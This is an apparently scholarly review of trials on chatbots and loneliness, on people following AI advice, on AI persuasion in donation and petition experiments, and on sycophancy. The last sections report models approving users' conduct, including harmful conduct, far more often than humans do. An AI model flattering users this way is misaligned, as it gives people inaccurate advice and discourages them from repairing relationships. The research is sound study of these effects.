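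The March 2025 version of the paper reported small differences between these conditions, such as less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text, after adjusting for how many minutes people used the chatbot. The abstract of the other version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any condition on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

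Adjusting for minutes may explain the disagreement, because people chose how long to talk after the researchers had assigned the conditions. Suppose a lively voice keeps both contented and lonely people talking for 20 minutes, while text keeps only the lonely ones that long. Among people who talked for 20 minutes, the voice users would then be less lonely than the text users, even if neither version had changed how lonely anyone was. Random assignment protects the unadjusted comparison from this bias, so its null result is more reliable.

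The assigned topic did affect whom people said they would confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed whether the same 981 people said they would discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would with a human. People could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: start | End | Would choose a human: start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
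| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

After adjusting for people's initial preference and for text or voice, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the free-choice group. The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. The fall in choosing a human did not clearly differ between the free-choice and non-personal groups.

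Because the researchers assigned the topics, this difference supports a causal claim about what people come to prefer. However, only 39 per cent of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and those who left may have differed from one group to another. The groups were also surprisingly far apart at the start, with 31.6 per cent choosing AI in one and 20.2 per cent in another. The answers are stated preferences, the second level on the four-level scale, and the researchers did not check whom participants later talked to.

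### Heavier use and loneliness

Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more signs of problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano, who reviewed the trial, describe these associations as small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06.

Participants in this comparison chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked longer. Comparing only people who were equally lonely at the start would help, but events during the trial could still affect both loneliness and use. For example, a woman whose friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other.

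The deactivation trial provides a rough check on whether long daily use makes people lonely. If it does, those who used AI most each day should have benefited most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found that daily time had almost no bearing on the effect (β = 0.002, p = 0.965), but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more (β = −0.109, p = 0.021). They suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day. Early adopters may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to habit.

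Averaged over all nine conditions, participants in the ChatGPT trial became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused these changes. The chatbot may have eased loneliness and so removed a reason to go out, which would fit the replacement account, but something unrelated, such as bad weather, could also have kept people at home.

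### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments on what happens when people don't get the confidant they asked for. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers instructed both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic.

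People who chose the AI and got it enjoyed the conversation more, and felt more empathy from it, than people who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human but got the AI did not rate it higher on either measure. A model rated the AI's replies equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference seems to have come from how people perceived them. Earlier studies often found AI support better than human support, but these results suggest that this advantage is mainly limited to people who want an AI.

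The conversation affected whom people wanted to talk to next. Asked whom they would prefer next time, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI, against 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The difference held whether people had first chosen the AI or a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that people become more willing to confide again in whomever they happened to confide in before.

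Of the 529 people who talked to the AI, 358 (68 per cent) had chosen it beforehand, so the preference for AI in this group rose by only about 2 points. Of the 415 who talked to a human, 258 (62 per cent) had first chosen the AI, and this share fell by about 17 points. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from people who talked to a stranger and would do so again. They also rated the stranger as much less judgemental than they had expected, and fear of judgement was one of the main reasons for choosing an AI.

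So the experiments are at least as much evidence that people are drawn to human company as that they are drawn to AI. In daily life, however, an AI is always available, unlike a patient stranger with five minutes to spare, so path dependence may still move people towards AI over time.

Participants made these choices right after the conversation, and the alternative to the AI was a stranger, not a friend or a sister. The researchers also excluded about 23 per cent of people in the human condition, compared with 11 per cent in the AI condition. People in the human condition were often excluded because a chat partner dropped out or wrote too little. The researchers report similar results when they include everyone who talked with their assigned partner.

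### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can at least show which change tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and those who used them more felt more isolated four months later, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* explains.

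With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. The broader measure changes slowly, so it may miss passing feelings that the single question picks up. Alternatively, the single question may have been picking up noise. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

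The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Even if one clearly came before the other, that would not prove that it was the cause. A man whose marriage is slowly failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, but he might have felt just as isolated without it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. This is another mediation result, and it is open to the same doubt because people with little human contact already have reason to seek a companion.

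### Who gains company and who loses it

Neither account predicts much effect on an adult with an ordinary social life who chats for ten minutes a day, and the Replika trial found little. Ten minutes is too short to replace much time with friends, and someone who already has enough company doesn't need a chatbot to provide it.

The evidence for the supplement account is strongest for people who are lonely at a particular moment and have nobody to talk to. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a stranger, and better than watching YouTube. The relief returned each day for a week but didn't build up, so a companion can help in the moment but may do little about long-term loneliness.

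Some severely lonely people may benefit more from chatbots. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a study of severely lonely students in China who became less lonely as they kept using Replika, measured after one, three and five months. Guingrich and Graziano did not select people for loneliness, which may be why they found no such benefit. In their Replika group, the 31 more vulnerable members reported no more influence on their relationships than the other 47, but these groups are small.

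There is less evidence that chatbots encourage people to seek out others. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without the app. The result is promising for an app designed to improve wellbeing, but it is weak evidence about a companion that pleads with users to stay. Because the comparison group received no app, a diary might also have worked as well.

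The replacement account looks strongest when another person is available. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in which first-year college students texted daily with either a chatbot built to act like an ideal friend or another student picked at random. Only those paired with a student became less lonely. De Freitas points out that these pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped. But meeting in person, and perhaps getting to know the other student's friends, is part of what a human acquaintance offers, and a student who spends those weeks texting the chatbot misses it.

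Strong attachment to an AI isn't a reliable sign that someone is worse off. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, divided 467 people who used AI socially into five groups by how they related to it. The group closest to the AI averaged 2.63 on a seven-point loneliness scale, and the most detached group averaged 4.05. Group membership explained 34 per cent of the variation in how connected and cared for people felt through using the AI, but only 4 per cent of the variation in loneliness. People were surveyed only once, so the difference in loneliness may arise because people with good social lives find it easier to enjoy an AI's company too. Even the closest group averaged slightly below the midpoint when asked whether the AI could feel, so people can apparently treat it as company without believing it has feelings.

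What people discuss with ChatGPT may be a better guide to whether it replaces human contact than how much they use it. In the ChatGPT trial, a month of personal conversation shifted people's choice of confidant away from humans and towards AI, while a month of non-personal conversation barely changed it. Someone who has talked to ChatGPT about their marriage for years is therefore more likely to be replacing human contact than someone who uses it all day for work. Testing this would require knowing how often that person still talks to a friend about their marriage, which these trials did not record.

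## Whether people act on a model's advice or persuasion

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied how often people act on a model's personal advice. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and asked them two to three weeks later what they had done. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the month-long trial of warm and cold models.

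### Three quarters say they followed the advice

Participants first chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine kinds of conversation. In eight, participants discussed a problem from their chosen topic with GPT-4o. These eight varied in how much the prompt stressed safety, how specific it required the advice to be, and whether the model had access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. About 95 per cent of participants returned for the follow-up.

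Of the people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6 per cent said they had followed its advice. The rate stayed above 60 per cent for high-stakes advice, meaning advice that a model rated as consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming. Among people who described their problem as very serious, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice. The researchers did not assign the stakes at random, so they can't say whether higher stakes make people more or less cautious.

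In the hobby group, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed advice. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two groups received different advice and GPT-4o made more suggestions per message about personal problems. If people follow any given suggestion with probability 0.2, whatever its subject, someone who hears three suggestions will follow at least one with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. With six suggestions, the probability rises to 74 per cent. A gap like the one in the trial could therefore appear even if people took advice about their health no more seriously than advice about hobbies.

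The 75.6 per cent figure is based on people's own reports of what they did, which is the third level on the four-level scale. Some of them might have done the same thing without the conversation. Sensible advice, such as seeing a doctor about a bad back, often matches what people already intend to do, so a high rate of following it may partly reflect plans they already had.

No participant in the trial got advice from a person, so the trial can't show whether people follow advice from AI as readily as they would advice from a sister or a careers adviser. It does show that most people who discuss a personal problem with a chatbot later say they acted on the conversation, which no one could infer from the popularity of such chats alone.

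One comparison within the trial avoids most of these problems, because the researchers assigned participants to the two groups at random, and both groups discussed the same kinds of problem and received advice equally often. When the model had access to participants' details and questionnaire answers, 77.7 per cent said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent when it did not. This access therefore led about one more person in 25 to report following the advice, though the 95 per cent interval runs from nearly zero to 8 percentage points.

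The advice did not improve people's wellbeing compared with a chat about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of wellbeing (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up the difference was only 0.02 points, which could easily have been chance. Between 6 and 8 per cent of people in each condition had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by then.

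People who followed advice improved more than people who ignored it. But this was equally true of those who had talked about hobbies, so it may only mean that people who are ready to change something are also more likely to feel better. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. A second model also checked each reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful, a safeguard that ordinary users lack. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one flagged reply.

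### A trusted adviser and an unchanged donation

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, included a human adviser, which Luettgau and colleagues had not, and studied a decision about money. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. If a participant won, the researchers would split the money that way. Before participants decided, the researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or get no advice. They told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to an AI or a person.

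The experiment had 572 participants, of whom 423 made the decision and the rest served as advisers. People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.64 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale) and found its advice much more convincing. The AI also averaged 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave more facts about the charity.

| Advice from | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
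|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| Nobody | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. To see how much this rules out, we need the smallest effect that the experiment would probably have detected. By the usual standard, an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level, this is

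smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

People advised by the AI gave £4.60 less than people with no adviser, with a test statistic of 1.59. Dividing the difference by that statistic gives a standard error of about £2.90. The smallest detectable difference was therefore about £8, or more than a quarter of the average donation.

The same standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI advice, from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that talking to this AI did not make people much more generous, but poor evidence that the AI had no effect, because the interval includes a fall of up to a third. Maier and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. "No difference" predicted the data 2.4 times as well as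 "some difference" when they compared AI advice with no advice, which is weak support, and 5.2 times as well when they compared the AI with human advisers.

Everyone with an adviser had named a provisional amount before the conversation, and that amount accounted for about two thirds of the variation in final donations. Adjusting this second comparison for the provisional amount lowers the smallest detectable difference between AI and human advice to roughly £4.50, and there was still no significant difference. However, naming an amount first may have made people reluctant to change it, and users who ask a chatbot for advice don't always have a figure in mind.

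The two kinds of adviser may have had such similar effects because they gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' averaged £35.90. But when the researchers put the donation decision directly to the same model, with no participant involved, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

This difference is not very surprising on the simulator view, because a conversation with someone who is thinking of giving £20 is a different context from a bare question. Maier and colleagues attribute the difference to the model accommodating the user's perspective. A model's own answer to a moral question is therefore a poor guide to what it will advise a particular user. If the advice mostly follows users' wishes, the conversation may change little about what they do, even if they rate it highly.

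### When the model is told to raise money

A model that argues for a donation can have a large effect. In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before choosing, 1,528 of them chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to persuade them to give by explaining what individual donations achieve. Another 1,019 talked to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group of 341 chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

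People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more out of each pound than the control group (95 per cent interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). Claude raised both the share of people who gave anything and the average gift among those who did. This evidence is at the top of the four-level scale because the researchers assigned the conversations at random and measured money that participants gave up, though a pound is a small sum.

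The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why they raised less than Claude. Typing may have held them back. In another experiment in the paper, about political opinions, elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 90 seconds on each, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models' advantage disappeared, but they did not repeat this test with donations. The donation result therefore shows that Claude is better than canvassers at raising money by text message, but a canvasser at the front door might do better.

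The earlier experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) extend the result to political action. Models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

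### Why the results differ

Low statistical power can't explain why Claude raised donations in one experiment while ChatGPT did not in the other. An increase of 21.3 per cent of the available money would have been more than £20 in the lottery, and Maier and colleagues would almost certainly have detected that. People may not give away the same share of a possible £97 as of a certain £1, but the researchers would probably have detected an increase even if it were less than half as large. They could easily have missed a much smaller effect. In the first petition experiment, persuasion also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition, by 4.9 per cent of the bonus. The same share in the lottery would be about £4.75, and the comparison with people who had no adviser had only a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting that.

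The baseline explains little either, because people who got no advice in the lottery experiment gave only 31 per cent of the prize, which left plenty for an adviser to talk them into giving. The people the AI was compared with were also harder to beat in the fundraising experiment. They were professionals with a goal, whereas those in the lottery experiment were ordinary participants with instructions much like the AI's.

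Participants in the lottery experiment knew whether their adviser was a human or an AI, whereas those in the fundraising experiment did not know whether they were talking to an AI. Knowing may not make people more wary. In the lottery experiment, people with an AI adviser trusted it more than others trusted a human one, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

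The model's aim is a more plausible explanation. Maier and colleagues told ChatGPT only that a user would ask for advice about the donation and that it should keep to the subject. It gave participants plenty of information but didn't push them in a consistent direction, and its reassurance of those who wanted to keep the money may have offset any encouragement it gave to generous ones. Claude had one goal in every conversation. The first prompt called for an adviser and the second for a fundraiser, and users may respond very differently to these two characters even when the same kind of system plays both.

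The donations in the first petition experiment fit this explanation. The models were told to get a signature, and people gave 4.9 per cent more of their bonus to the organisation. In the experiment where the goal was a donation, the effect was more than four times as large. The two experiments also used different models and causes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

People can find a model convincing and still not act on what it says. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first petition experiment. The combinations from which participants said they learned more also changed their opinions of the petition more (a correlation of 0.87), but did not lead more of them to sign it (−0.15). In the second experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best prompts for changing opinions but the worst of eight for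 getting signatures. Participants in the lottery experiment found the AI informative and convincing, but gave no more than the others.

These correlations compare only a few conditions, which produced similar numbers of signatures, so the petition experiments could easily have missed a real relationship between changes in opinion and action. A further analysis, which Hackenburg and colleagues describe as exploratory, suggests why the two might not go together. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and gained signatures mainly among people who did. Existing supporters may need only a little encouragement to sign, whereas people who have just been persuaded may not be ready to act.

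The kind of decision probably matters too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about physics, probability and logic, each with one right answer. Participants then discussed some of the questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In an experiment where participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of good advice persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for an AI with a record of bad advice. Without this feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time, no less often than one that was always right (38 per cent). In another experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers.

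Greater trust in AI therefore does affect people's decisions when the question has an answer they are unsure of. Someone choosing how much of a prize to keep is less likely to think that an adviser knows better, because the choice isn't a question of fact. The personal problems in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues fall between these two cases. People usually know what they want from a job or a marriage but not how to get it, and they have asked for help, so following a suggestion serves their own goals. Feedback on such advice is slow and unclear. A man who leaves his job on a chatbot's advice may need a year to find out whether the advice was good, and he will never learn what would have happened if he had stayed.

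None of these experiments varied only the model's aim. A direct test would repeat the lottery and randomly assign people to an AI instructed to advise neutrally, to argue for giving, or to argue for keeping the money. If the aim matters, people should donate more than the neutral group when the AI argues for giving, and less when it argues for keeping the money. Repeating the test with a £1 prize would show how much the size of the stake contributes.

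### Advice from a model that knows the user

Companies increasingly let assistants remember earlier conversations and store facts about the user, which could make their advice more influential. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The model received summaries of the earlier conversations in the first group, a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and character in the second, and no personal information in the third.

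Repeated use changed people's views of the model more than personalisation did. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the model, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. Neither form of personalisation made people feel closer to it. In the month-long trial of warm and cold models, access to earlier chats also had little effect on most outcomes.

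After the first day, people were less willing to act on advice from the personalised models than from the ordinary one, by between a third and two fifths of a standard deviation. Willingness then rose faster in the group with questionnaire profiles than in the ordinary group, closing about half of the gap by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a model they have just met seems to know them. However, people were nearly as reluctant to act on advice from the model with memory, which had no memories to draw on that first day. It had the same instructions for personalising replies, and the researchers note that these may explain the reluctance.

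The trial by Luettgau and colleagues found the opposite, that personal details made people slightly more likely to follow advice. It relied on people's reports of what they did over the following weeks, while the other trial used a rating given straight after the conversation. People might dislike a suggestion that seems to assume too much and still follow it later because it suits their circumstances. The two trials also used different models and prompts, so neither gives a firm estimate of what personalisation does in general.

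Akbulut and colleagues also tested for over-reliance more directly. At the end of the week, the model suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants chose which suggestions to accept, believing that their bonus partly depended on their choices. Personalisation did not make them accept more impossible suggestions. Participants whose model had memory accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions on average, but the researchers did not correct this result for the many outcomes they tested.

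Five days of advice from a model may also have affected how people felt about asking others for advice. Over the week, participants in the ordinary and memory groups became less comfortable seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. The group with questionnaire profiles did not show this fall, and was significantly more comfortable than the ordinary group about asking experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a person. That explanation does not fit well with the closeness ratings, which were about the same in every group. Since everyone talked to a model, the fall might also have had another cause, such as answering the same questions twice. The fall is consistent with the ChatGPT trial, in which a month of personal conversation made people less inclined to confide in a human.

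### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion after a persuasive conversation fades, and how fast it fades matters more for an election months away than for a donation made on the spot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect on their opinions remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from their three experiments on political opinion to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did so, after a median of ten months. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

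Together these figures suggest that the decline slows. If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, only 1 per cent would be left after five months and 0.01 per cent after ten, but about 14 per cent was left. One possible reason is that most people drift back to their old view within weeks, while a few change their minds for good. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, and the interval around the later figure is wide.

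Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months can't simply come from participants trying to please the researchers. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points may have faded partly because some participants were being polite at first, and partly because people forgot what they had read or heard other arguments in the meantime.

Other changes have lasted better, at least over shorter periods. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), 400 people rated their own intellectual humility, and those who had a reflective conversation with an AI kept their full initial gain after 14 days. But people who rate themselves as humbler may not behave any differently in an argument. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared a conversation with an AI tutor to a textbook passage as ways of correcting false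 beliefs. The tutor worked better at first, but its advantage had shrunk two months later, when both groups still did better than a control group. A test on the same day may therefore overstate the tutor's lasting advantage over a good textbook.

Correcting a false belief also doesn't teach people to spot others. In a four-week study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot consistently corrected people's mistakes while they used it. When they judged further items without it later in the same session, their accuracy fell from week to week. Their accuracy at the start of each session did not fall in the same way, so they seem to have recovered between sessions, but they did not get better at judging for themselves.

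The effect on giving did not last either. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they would donate to Save the Children. Neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. A temporary effect can still matter if the conversation comes just before an action that is hard to reverse, such as a payment, a signature or a vote. Each person had only one conversation in the experiment, so it is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

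## Agreement from the model and disputes with other people

In the lottery experiment, ChatGPT seems to have fitted its advice to what each participant already wanted. The same tendency matters more in a quarrel, because the model gets only one side's account and its advice also affects the other person. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers had mostly studied it with factual claims, such as whether a model agrees that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied approval of the user's own conduct, which is harder to check against a fact.

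### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. For the first and third sets, GPT-4o labelled each reply, and the researchers calculated

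endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

On the requests for advice, answers from Reddit users and professional columnists had an endorsement rate of 39 per cent. The paper reports that the models' average rate was 48 per cent higher. This seems to mean percentage points, because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would make the models' average about 87 per cent. The models' average was 47 per cent on the harmful statements, which had no human answers for comparison.

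The formula leaves out replies that take no clear position. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice were counted, so the result does not mean that models openly approved of nearly nine in ten users. The earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which has the same title, also gives approving replies as a share of all replies. On that measure, two small models approved less often than people did on the requests for advice, and the other models still approved more often.

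The Reddit result is harder to interpret. The researchers chose only posts whose top comment condemned the poster, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models, limited to a one-word verdict, cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases. Random verdicts would clear about half, so this figure alone doesn't show that models lean towards the user. The comparison on requests for advice is better evidence of that.

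In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) raised questions about the study's methods, including whether popular online comments are a fair standard, since people flatter each other too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that they had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute because many users expect a neutral opinion from AI. They don't know whether close friends would have agreed more or less often than the strangers. The study's models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may agree with users at different rates.

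### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. Participants did not know that the forum had judged the poster wrong in all four. In the third, people recalled a dispute of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the model instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, or to one instructed to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

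Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right, from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about repair: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on these scales, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Dispute | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
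|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Participant's own | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

In people's own disputes, the model's approval raised their average belief that they were right by about 25 per cent and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10 per cent. The smaller effects are unsurprising, because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's and so have more to weigh against the model's opinion.

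A warm, friendly tone made no detectable difference to either rating. The month-long trial of warm and cold models could not separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy, because its warm models were also more sycophantic. At least after one written reply, approval rather than warmth seems to affect how people judge a dispute. Telling participants that the reply came from a person made them trust it more but did not make it more influential.

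People rated the approving model's replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality across the three experiments. In the live conversations, their willingness to use the model again for similar questions was 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted its competence and morals more, by 0.43 and 0.45 points respectively on scales from 0 to 7.

Many people don't seem to notice the flattery. In their written comments, 7 per cent of those who talked to the approving model mentioned its objectivity or fairness, compared with 8 per cent of those who talked to the disapproving one. One reason may be that models often express approval in careful, neutral language. Stanford University (2026) describes a test in which a user admitted pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model answered that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine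 wish to understand the relationship.

The experiments had no neutral model, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. Someone whose chatbot calls his behaviour morally unacceptable may well become less sure of himself. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that people often mistook replies meant to be neutral for approval.

### Three weeks of agreement

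In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral model, and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. GPT-4o's replies tend to be approving even without instructions, so a second pass removed approving language from the neutral version's replies.

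At the end, people with the agreeing version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with the agreeing version would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person with the neutral version about 56 per cent of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the result needs repeating. People with the agreeing version did not report spending less time with others.

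People who used the agreeing version also became more inclined to take personal problems to the model. Both groups still preferred close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the agreeing version. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the model, by 0.56 points. This gap was only 0.13 points with the agreeing version, although both groups felt about equally well understood by other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In their mediation analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction, but people already disappointed in their friends might also rate the chatbot more highly by comparison.

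Another experiment, with 592 people, found something similar after a single conversation. Those who talked to the agreeing version expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26). People who feel this way might put off a difficult conversation with a friend, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone did.

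During the three weeks, people with the agreeing version felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeing model did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with a neutral model. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found on people's belief that they were right may therefore have come from the disapproving model lowering that belief. But the evidence is mixed, because in a further experiment people felt that the agreeing version gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next than the neutral one did.

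### From approval to reliance

These results suggest a vicious circle in which the model agrees with the user, the user becomes surer of being right and does less to resolve the quarrel, and the user turns to the model more as the friendship weakens. Cheng and colleagues warn that repeated use may displace human relationships, but researchers have tested only some of these steps.

| Proposed step | Tested by random assignment? | Result |
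|---|---|---|
| Approval makes people surer they are right | Yes | Clear compared with disapproval, uncertain compared with a neutral model |
| Being surer makes people less willing to repair | No | Both ratings changed in the same experiments |
| Approval makes people less willing to repair | Yes, compared with disapproval | Lower stated willingness |
| Less repair makes people rely more on the model | No | Unknown |
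| Approval makes people rely more on the model | Yes | More willing to return to it and seek its advice |

Cheng and colleagues measured people's belief that they were right at the same time as their willingness to repair the relationship, so the first may not have caused the second. Their exploratory analysis found that the approving model seldom encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view, which suggests another explanation. People who are not thinking about someone's hurt feelings may see less reason to apologise, however sure they are that they were right.

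People may also come to rely more on the model without their disputes getting worse. In the three-week trial, people's greater inclination to seek the model's advice was associated with feeling understood by it, not with feeling more certain. When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

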